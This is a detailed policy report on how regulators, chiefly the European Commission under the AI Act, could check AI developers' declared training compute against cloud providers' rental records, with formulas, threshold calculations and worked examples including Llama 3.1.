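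The main requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a licence to supply advanced chips to certain data centres. A company needs one if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre begins providing such a service later, the owner, operator or other party transferring the chips to that use needs a licence. Data centres that were already providing it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

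Access becomes significant above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Export rules calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles but the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. Using TPP therefore avoids the dispute over number formats that Executive Order 14110 left open.

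The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in that order. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A provider couldn't stay below the threshold merely by dividing a customer's chips between two such facilities.

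To comply, data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. The Bureau could also learn from licence applications which facilities serve Chinese companies on a large scale. This information would help a regulator work out which records to request. The rule also requires reports as a condition of shipping chips without a licence to US-headquartered companies in five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Those reports cover hardware deliveries, not what anybody later trains on the hardware.

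A licence for computing capacity is a poor substitute for a report on a training run. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A customer could need a licensed data centre without training a model near either threshold, and one with many more chips could pass 10^26 in two months. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so a provider relying on the exemption would need some evidence of what its customer was running. For other work, the rule applies whether the customer trains one large model, trains several small ones or answers users' questions. The rule does not cover American developers, whose figures the state laws depend on, unless they have a parent company in one of the listed countries.

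## Checking EU notifications when cloud providers have no duty to report

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a legal right to see a developer's training compute figure. No current US arrangement gives a regulator this right. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. But the Act doesn't require cloud providers to report, so the Commission has to get rental records through the developer or persuade the cloud provider to volunteer them.

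### What a developer must notify and document

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, under Article 51, these are the most advanced models of their time or models with an equivalent impact. That is hard to judge directly, so the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can update this threshold as the technology changes.

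The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it, according to *Article 52*, a page in the Commission's online guide to the Act. The notice must include enough information to show that the model has met or will meet the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that developers can know this in advance because large training runs take a lot of planning and developers allocate the computing power upfront. A dated cloud reservation could therefore help show when a developer knew the model would meet the threshold, as well as how much computing power it used.

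A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model it hasn't been notified of as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. So if cloud records suggest that a developer's figure is too low, the Commission could consider designating the model without first proving that anybody lied.

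Article 53 separately requires developers to keep technical documentation, even for models below the threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, the documentation must cover the computational resources used in training, the training time and the model's design, and the developer must hand over relevant parts on request. A developer that keeps its model just below the threshold should therefore still have a written compute figure that the Commission can request, unlike under Executive Order 14110.

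Developers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. This is a problem for checking compute, because an open-source developer that understated its figure could also escape the duty to document it.

The documentation must also give the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could estimate compute from energy data and compare the result with the developer's figure. This works if the energy figure comes from a meter. But a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption can base the figure on the computation used, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*. An understated compute figure would then produce an understated energy figure, and the two would still agree. The Commission would have to ask how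 the developer got its energy figure before treating it as independent evidence.

### Whom the Commission's powers reach

The EU AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its "provider", a term that does not refer to cloud providers. The definition in Article 3(3), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, covers anybody who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A company that only rents out chips is therefore not a provider. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 applies the Act to those who place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Californian developer that sells its model in Europe therefore has duties under the Act, but the owner of the Californian data centre where it trained the model does not.

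The European Commission's most useful power for checking compute is requesting information. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask the developer for its technical documentation and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". That looks broad enough to cover cloud contracts, invoices and exports of usage data. But all of these would come through the developer, which could leave out or alter an invoice.

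Amazon, Google and Microsoft complicate this because they develop general-purpose models as well as renting out hardware. The Commission can send them Article 91 requests about their own models, but it probably can't use the same power to get records about a customer. The article covers information needed to assess the compliance of the company that receives the request, and the number of chips Google rents to another developer has no bearing on whether Google's own model complies.

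Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance when information requests have not been enough, or to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The developer must give access to the model, including source code if the Commission asks for it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules for these evaluations. It says that access may extend to the model's weights, to everything the developer's own employees can use, and to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. The last item is of limited use for getting into a cloud provider's data centre, because the Commission addresses its decision to the developer, which can only give access to what it controls. The hardware that hosts a finished model may also be in a different place from the hardware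 that trained it, perhaps with a different company. Evaluators who could log in to the developer's cloud account might find old usage reports there, though the developer could object that these have little to do with evaluating the model.

Fines also apply only to developers. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether deliberately or through negligence. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than the $10,000 fine attached to the US survey of developers. A cloud provider that volunteered a false statement would face no fine under Article 101, although national laws against fraud might apply.

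The July regulation gives the Commission five years from the offence to impose a fine. An information request restarts this period, normally up to a total of ten years. The Act doesn't require cloud providers to keep their records that long, so the Commission could still have the power to punish a false figure after the best evidence that it was false is gone. Requesting the records early, or asking the provider to preserve them, would reduce this problem.

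### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Commission page copied by SCAI, an AI centre at Sorbonne University. The Commission may therefore not yet be able to insist on a documented compute figure for some older models.

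The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties specific to that category. The AI Office must therefore have had some idea of which developers belonged in it.

It is not clear whether the Commission asked any developers about compute. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described requests about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some developers had received no safety request because the Commission was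 already in close contact with them. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about safety incidents.

These priorities are understandable. Several leading developers had just suffered serious security incidents, and nobody doubts that their largest models are above 10^25 FLOP. Checking compute matters more for a developer that is near the threshold or has said nothing. Even so, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

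That would need staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an earlier Pour Demain report, which judged the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But the Commission has shown it is willing to threaten developers. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. That gives developers a good reason to answer questions about their cloud contracts.

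Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. A public list would help check reported compute, because people who know about a large training run, including the cloud provider's staff, could notice if the resulting model was missing.

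The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, did not change the Commission's position towards cloud providers. The Commission's online text of the AI Act, which marks the omnibus amendments, shows none in Articles 52, 91, 92 or 101. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, and added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. A reporting duty could instead be included in the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in 2025 mainly as a way to expand Europe's data-centre capacity.

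### Could the EU make cloud providers report?

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues consider this option technically feasible, but the legal side is harder. The EU would first have to create a duty to report. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so it would then have to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments, above all the United States.

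The 75% figure probably understates the problem, because it counts a small server hall and a giant AI campus as one data centre each. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5%. If training runs were distributed in proportion to computing power, a duty limited to data centres in Europe would miss about 19 out of 20 runs.

The US government could not solve this at present, even if it were willing to help, because it has no collection of cloud providers' reports on American developers to share. It could make individual enquiries for the Commission, but would need its own legal basis to do so.

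However, the location of a data centre matters less if the company that owns it does business in Europe. To sell models in Europe, developers must already meet duties under the AI Act that they may have to carry out elsewhere. A future law could do the same for cloud providers, by requiring any company that sells cloud services in the EU to report large training runs anywhere in the world if the customer intends to sell the model in Europe. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would find it hard to give up their European customers to avoid this. The law would still miss cloud providers with no European business. It could also put an American company in a difficult position if the US government objected to it handing over a domestic customer's records. The jurisdiction problem is therefore serious, but how far the EU could solve it depends partly on how much political conflict it would accept.

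Checking is also harder because 10^25 FLOP is no longer very much compute. At 40% utilisation, it takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, or roughly 4,800 chips running for two months. The EU's lower threshold therefore brings in smaller cloud providers that could not have hosted a run above the US threshold, and each would be another company to identify, persuade and perhaps pursue abroad.

### A statement from the cloud provider, with the customer's permission

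Given these obstacles, Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary approach. Regulators would encourage developers to ask their cloud providers for data as proof of compliance, and the cloud providers would be free to refuse. They do not work out the procedure, but it could run like this:

1. The developer gives the Commission a signed list of every company that supplied hardware for the model, with the accounts and subsidiaries it used to rent it.
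2. For each company on the list, the developer signs an authorisation to disclose specified records for a specified period.
3. The Commission sends the authorisation and a standard form to the cloud provider, using contact details that it has found for itself.
4. The cloud provider fills in the form from its billing system. It gives the type and number of chips, the accelerator-hours for each month and any code that the developer attached to the run, and states whether any records are missing.
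5. An authorised officer signs the form and sends it straight to the Commission, without passing it through the developer.
6. The Commission compares the hours with those behind the developer's compute figure, and asks both companies about any difference.

The form should ask for hours rather than total FLOP, because the cloud provider would usually have to get the FLOP figure from the developer.

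The existing rules allow such a statement. The July regulation requires people who send documents to the Commission electronically to use a qualified electronic signature, which in EU law has the same effect as a handwritten one. It also covers outsiders who supply documents voluntarily. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, these outsiders accept that the accused developer may get access to what they supplied, with some protection for business secrets. That might deter a rival with sensitive information, but a cloud provider has less to worry about because most of what it would disclose is already on the developer's bills.

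Permission from the customer also removes much of the jurisdiction problem. A cloud provider in Texas can answer a letter at its customer's request without submitting to EU law. Its main objection to answering, its duty of confidentiality to the customer, no longer applies. It might still refuse because of the work involved or the risk of being blamed for a mistake. A developer could address this by requiring the statement in its rental contract before training starts, when it has the most bargaining power.

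Financial auditors use much the same procedure to check a company's cash. The company authorises its bank to reply, the auditor sends the request, and the bank answers the auditor directly. International Standard on Auditing 505 requires auditors to keep control of these requests, because a client that handles the letters could forge them. Auditors of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, relied on a letter supposedly from Bank of America that confirmed about €3.95 billion in an account. In 2003, Bank of America said that the letter was fake and the account did not exist. A developer that forwards its own cloud invoices to the Commission could forge them too.

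Cloud statements would be weaker evidence than bank confirmations in one respect. A bank confirms the balance that the auditor wants to know, but a cloud provider can confirm only the hours rented, not the training compute.

The Commission also has less leverage than an auditor when permission is refused. If a client won't let an auditor contact its bank, the auditor can treat this as a warning sign and may eventually decline to give the accounts a clean opinion. A developer, by contrast, doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Article 91 obliges the developer to supply information, but it is doubtful whether that includes authorizing someone else to supply it. If a developer refused, the Commission could demand its contracts and invoices under threat of a fine, which would provide much of the same data in a less reliable form.

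Honest developers might well agree to take part. A developer whose model is at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would benefit from a statement that supports its figure, because it could otherwise face repeated questions about whether it should have notified. The exercise would add little for a developer that is far above the threshold and has already notified.

### The supplier that the developer leaves out

This check can miss compute from a supplier that the developer hides, because the developer will not authorise that supplier to speak to the Commission. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 4,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation, which comes to 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its cloud provider confirms the 5.76 million accelerator-hours. But the developer also used 2,000 H100s from a second company, which it did not list, for the same period and at the same utilisation. The true total is about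 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, even though the first provider's records match the developer's report.

Bank confirmations have the same weakness. They work well for showing that a declared account exists but much less well for finding one the client never mentioned, so auditors also look for traces of undeclared accounts elsewhere, such as in payments. The Commission would likewise need other evidence to find a hidden supplier.

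The Commission could make it harder for a developer to hide a supplier by asking for a general authorisation instead of one for each named company. The developer would permit any cloud provider to tell the Commission whether it had rented chips to the developer or its subsidiaries during the period. The Commission could then send the authorisation to every large cloud provider, including those the developer had not listed, and ask each to reply even if it had rented them no chips. In the example, the Commission might find the second supplier this way. A developer that agreed to name its suppliers but refused to sign the general authorisation would also need to explain why.

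This still would not catch everything. The Commission can write only to cloud providers it knows about, and at 10^25 FLOP there are many candidates. A supplier that had agreed to keep quiet could ignore the request, and since it has no duty to answer, its silence would prove nothing. A search for the developer's name would also miss chips that somebody else had rented on its behalf.

In these cases, the signed list of suppliers may be more useful than the replies. If the Commission requests the list under Article 91, the developer must supply it and can be fined for deliberately or negligently leaving out a company. An employee might reveal the missing supplier three years later, after the usage data is gone. The Commission might then be unable to establish how much compute the model took, but it could still fine the developer for the incomplete list.

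## Getting a developer figure that can be checked

Training compute can be calculated in two ways, and cloud records can help check only the hardware-based one. A regulator therefore needs to know which method and inputs the developer used.

### The two formulas

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × L × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. L is the length of the run in seconds. U is the average utilisation, written as a fraction, so 40% becomes 0.4.

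The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate the training compute of a small language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. They convert the hours to seconds, then multiply by 989 trillion FLOP per second and by an assumed utilisation of 50%, which gives roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same hours would give 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%.

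The parameter method uses this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes two operations, because the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running total. The backward pass takes about four, because the chips calculate both how each parameter affected the error and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer.

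Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. The simple formula is about 6% lower because it leaves out attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention takes more computation per token as texts get longer. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used texts of 131,000. A developer that trained a model mainly on very long texts would need the detailed count.

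### What shifts the result

Many models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count in the formula would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is 15 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the EU threshold. The Commission could easily make this mistake because the *Model Documentation Form*, a template in the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, has a field for total parameters but no separate one for active parameters.

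Number formats complicate only the hardware method. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doesn't change a model's total. But the switch raises the chips' peak speed, so the developer has to use the right value of H for each phase of training. If jobs in different formats share a chip, monitoring tools can't report each format's utilisation separately. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format in that case, which may overstate the compute.

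Restarts usually matter less. When a chip fails, the developer repeats the work done since the last checkpoint, which adds accelerator-hours but no new training data. Failures interrupted Llama 3's training about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the interruptions reduced utilisation by only about 1%. The developer still has to average utilisation over all the hours it rented. If the chips ran at 40% utilisation but were idle for a tenth of the rental, U should be 0.36.

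Repeating calculations to save memory can have a much larger effect. If the software repeats every forward pass once, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission excludes these repeats from training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also excludes them in its guidance, the *Issue Brief*, reasoning that repeats don't make the model more capable. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the Forum's exclusions, including this one, create loopholes. The Forum's reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to track capability, but a developer should also report the total including repeats so that a regulator can interpret readings from the chips.

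This is also why the developer has to specify which kind of utilisation it measured. Model FLOP utilisation leaves out the repeats, while hardware FLOP utilisation includes them. People often confuse the two, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. The Commission's definition calls for model FLOP utilisation.

Developers commonly calculate model FLOP utilisation with the parameter formula. They multiply 6 by the active parameters and the tokens processed per second, then divide by the chips' combined peak speed. If a developer puts that result into the hardware formula, the chips, speed and time cancel out and leave 6 × P × D. The two methods will then agree even if the developer has the wrong number of active parameters. To get an independent figure, the developer would have to take utilisation from the chips' performance counters and subtract the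 repeated operations.

A regulator can at least check whether the reported utilisation is plausible. Utilisation usually falls between 20% and 60%. In its guidance for training software, the Kempner Institute, an AI research centre at Harvard University, treats 25–40% as typical for large models on H100s and 40–55% as well tuned. It advises users to look for a fault if the figure is below 25%, and to check whether they have counted some operations twice if it is above 55%. A developer that reported 12% for a long and expensive run would have to explain why it had used so little of the computing capacity it paid for.

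### How far apart two honest figures can be

The Commission lets developers choose their method, as long as they judge the true figure to be within 30% of the one they report. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate. The margin applies in both directions, so two acceptable estimates of the same run could differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

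This is close to the largest gap researchers have found in practice. Erben and colleagues, citing Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the typical difference was a factor of about 1.4.

A developer with full records should report its compute more accurately than the Commission's 30% error margin requires. The Frontier Model Forum would accept simplifications that together change the total by less than 5%. The Commission chose 30% partly because developers sometimes have to estimate compute before training is complete, which is a good reason for leniency about forecasts but a weaker one for figures reported after the run.

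Erben and colleagues want developers to report figures from both methods and suggest using their harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to the smaller number. The choice of average could decide whether a model near the threshold counts as exceeding it. The ordinary average of 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 is 1.05 × 10^25, but their harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10^25. A regulator should at least see both original figures, since an average hides the disagreement between them.

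### What the developer should file

In its *Estimation* guide, Epoch AI prefers the parameter method when enough information is available, because hardware estimates usually require assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum also considers the parameter method more precise. But Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulation because it is simple, works for almost any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. A regulator can ask the developer for a model's utilisation, which Epoch AI usually has to guess.

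If the developer declares the hardware method's inputs, such as accelerator-hours, a regulator can also compare them directly with cloud records before converting anything into FLOP. Estimating accelerator-hours from the parameter method's FLOP figure gives a very wide range. Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP could correspond to 18 million H100-hours at 60% utilisation or 53 million at 20%.

The developer should give these details separately for each phase, because the chips, number format and utilisation can all change. Here is what a filing might look like for an invented model:

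| | Pre-training | Training on long texts | Post-training | Can the cloud provider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider and site | A, Ohio | A, Ohio | B, Finland | Yes |
| Chips | 8,000 H100s | 4,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s | Yes |
| Dates | 1 March–29 April | 30 April–9 May | 15 May–3 June | Rental dates only |
| Accelerator-hours | 11.52 million | 0.96 million | 0.96 million | Yes |
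| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | Usually not |
| Measured utilisation | 38% | 32% | 20% | Only with detailed monitoring |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.56 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | Not by itself |

The total is about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training took the same number of accelerator-hours as the training on long texts but used about 25% more compute, because the higher speed of its 8-bit arithmetic outweighed its lower utilisation.

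The *Model Documentation Form* covers part of this list. It has fields for the length of training in days, the chip-days for each type of chip, the total compute to two significant figures and the method used to calculate it, but none for the cloud provider, site, number format or utilisation. It also accepts chip-days rounded to one significant figure, which is too coarse for a model near the threshold. An entry of 3 × 10^5 H100-days could mean 6.0 million to 8.4 million accelerator-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is between 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

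The developer also needs to keep evidence for the figures it files. Erben and colleagues' list includes the cluster specifications for each phase, expected and measured utilisation, the model's architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate. They would also like a formula for each phase, linked to the documents that support its inputs. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a justification for every estimate and exclusion. They compare this to financial accounting, where companies often have to estimate an asset's value. Which phases and side projects belong in the total is a separate question, but itemising them would let a regulator add or remove one without redoing the whole estimate.

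### When the figure is due

The AI Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start as soon as it "becomes known" that a model will meet the threshold, but developers learn this gradually. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer knows more about the final compute, though they warn that the timing varies between companies:

| Point | Typical timing | What the developer knows |
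|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute that will be available |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The design, a rough parameter count and the amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | How smaller trial runs performed, and so which design and settings work |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the hardware set aside for it |
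| Start of training | First day | Early measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months later | The final compute |

They recommend notification when the developer commits its resources. By then the developer can estimate its compute confidently but has not yet used most of it. Notification during infrastructure planning would give the regulator more time, but the plans could still change a lot. Notification at the end of training would give an exact figure, but too late for the regulator to prepare or step in.

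The Commission's guidelines lead to a similar result. A developer should estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. If it doesn't, the developer has to keep monitoring its compute use in case the total rises later. But a developer that commits its hardware three days before a run could notify the Commission on the eleventh day of training and still meet the deadline. How early developers commit is also uncertain, since the summary of Erben and colleagues' study gives three to four weeks before training, while the study's detailed timeline gives a later point.

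Erben and colleagues acknowledge that early notice reveals little about a model's risks, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer arguing that its model is harmless would also have to rely mainly on comparisons with existing models. Early notice is still useful for checking compute. The Commission can ask the cloud provider to preserve its records from the first day, and can get the developer's plan before anybody knows how the run will turn out.

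Erben and colleagues suggest that this first notice include the chips for each phase, the expected utilisation and number format, and the shortest and longest planned durations. A developer that reserves 8,000 H100s for 30 to 60 days and expects 40% utilisation is forecasting between 8.2 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines call for notice when a developer can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to meet the threshold, so this developer should probably notify even though its lowest estimate is below the threshold.

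The approach works less well if a developer keeps updating a model indefinitely, because there may be no single moment when it commits its resources. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period.

Whatever the trigger, the developer must later replace its forecast with a measured figure. Erben and colleagues propose a fuller submission when training ends and another when the model is final. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers report the estimate that triggered the notification and must separately keep their technical documentation up to date. The measured figure should therefore end up in the documentation, but the Commission may have to request it. The Commission should get the measured figure before checking the developer's report against a cloud bill, because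 a forecast would look like a false report whenever a run stopped early or continued past its planned end.

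## Turning rental records into an upper limit on training compute

A regulator can get three of the four quantities in the hardware formula without the developer's help. The cloud provider's bill gives the number of chips and the length of the rental, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed. Only utilisation is missing. Setting it to 100% gives the compute ceiling, the most computation that the rented chips could have performed:

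compute ceiling = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak speed in FLOP per second

If the developer rented several types of chip, the regulator calculates a ceiling for each and adds them up. Heim and colleagues point out that the total is useful even if nobody knows what the developer was running, because no single job can have used more compute than all of the developer's jobs combined.

### Reading the bill correctly

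Cloud providers often rent out whole nodes, so the hours on a bill may be node-hours. An H100 node typically contains eight chips, so a regulator who mistook node-hours for chip-hours would calculate an upper limit one-eighth as high as it should be.

The peak speed is also easy to get wrong. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a guide to the chips in its computing cluster, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the faster version of the H100. This figure assumes sparsity, and the speed without it is half as high. Nvidia gives the same number as the chip's 8-bit speed without sparsity. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on non-zero parameters, so the ceiling should use the speed without sparsity. The H100 also comes in a slower version that reaches about 757 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the bill just lists "H100", the regulator should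 assume the faster version. If the bill doesn't give the number format, the regulator should assume the fastest one the developer could have used for training, which for the H100 is 8-bit.

The official peak is a cautious upper limit for the H100. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous material out of training data, cites a maximum of 794.5 trillion operations per second for large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training. That is about 80% of the official 16-bit peak, and the paper's own training runs averaged 56%. Some other chips can slightly exceed their official peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training models with consumer graphics cards, measured 103% and 108% on two cards. For an unfamiliar chip, a regulator should run a test or add a margin of about 10%. If the cloud provider designed the chip itself, the provider may also be the regulator's only source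 for its speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking such figures roughly by comparing the new chip with known ones.

### Why the true figure is lower

Some of the hours on a bill may be idle time, and busy chips run well below their peak speed. The largest part of the gap between the upper limit and the actual training compute often comes from other work, because the same bill can cover experiments, abandoned runs and answering users' questions.

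*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. These are shares of spending rather than operations, and Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since researchers wait between jobs, debug code and restart failed attempts.

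A ceiling based on a company's whole bill can therefore be far too high to be informative. MiniMax rented all its research compute and spent $141 million on it in a year. At the $1.50 to $3 per accelerator-hour that Denain and Wu assume, that would buy 47 to 94 million hours. The 16-bit ceiling would then be 1.7 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above both the EU and US thresholds. But MiniMax spent less than a quarter of the money on final training runs, and divided that among several models.

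The upper limit is higher still for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion renting compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users. If OpenAI had spent all of this on H100s at $2 an hour, the limit would have been about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 100 times the US threshold. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

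A regulator can get a tighter upper limit by counting only the clusters and dates used for the training run, but it would usually have to rely on the developer to identify them.

### One bill that fits two stories

Suppose a developer rents 8,000 H100s from one cloud provider for 90 days. The bill lists 8,000 × 90 × 24 = 17.28 million accelerator-hours, or 6.22 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the upper limit is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips had trained a single model throughout at 40% utilisation, they would have performed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

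The developer reports training compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. This is about a seventh of the ceiling and a little over a third of the figure at 40% utilisation. It looks suspicious, but the bill is consistent with both of these accounts:

| Use of the chips | Honest report | Understated report |
|---|---|---|
| Final training of the model | 6.25 million hours | 15 million hours |
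| Experiments and abandoned runs | 6 million hours | 1 million hours |
| Serving users | 4 million hours | 0.5 million hours |
| Idle | 1.03 million hours | 0.78 million hours |
| **Total on the bill** | **17.28 million hours** | **17.28 million hours** |
| **Training compute at 40% utilisation** | **9 × 10^24 FLOP** | **2.2 × 10^25 FLOP** |

In the honest account, training takes 36% of the hours, a larger share than Denain and Wu found at any of the three companies, so the remaining hours are not suspicious in themselves. The understated account is also plausible. A company's yearly budget covers all its research, but the company may rent a particular cluster mainly for one large run, in which case it would be unremarkable for training to take 87% of the hours.

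Under the European Commission's guidelines, an honest developer can leave some rented hours out of its reported training compute. The guidelines don't require developers to count exploratory research, failed experiments in generating training data, or tests of the finished model, all of which still appear on the cloud provider's bill.

A much smaller misstatement would also hide a model above the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the developer would cross 10^25 FLOP by using another 0.7 million hours for training, or 4% of the bill. It would also cross by using the same 6.25 million hours at 45%. Either total would be within the Commission's 30% margin of error. No calculation from the bill can distinguish between cases this close together.

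### Testing the method on Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the ceiling because its hours and training compute are both known. Meta's public model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta used its own hardware instead of renting from a cloud provider, but the calculation is the same. The 16-bit ceiling is about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, almost three times the true figure of about 3.8 × 10^25. The ceiling is also above the US threshold of 10^26, so a regulator who mistook it for an estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded the threshold.

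Assuming 40% utilisation gives a much closer estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% too high. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports measured utilisation of 38–43%, but dividing the true compute by the ceiling gives only about 35%. Lost time explains part of the difference, since the paper reports only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The model card's hours may also include post-training, which the 3.8 × 10^25 figure leaves out.

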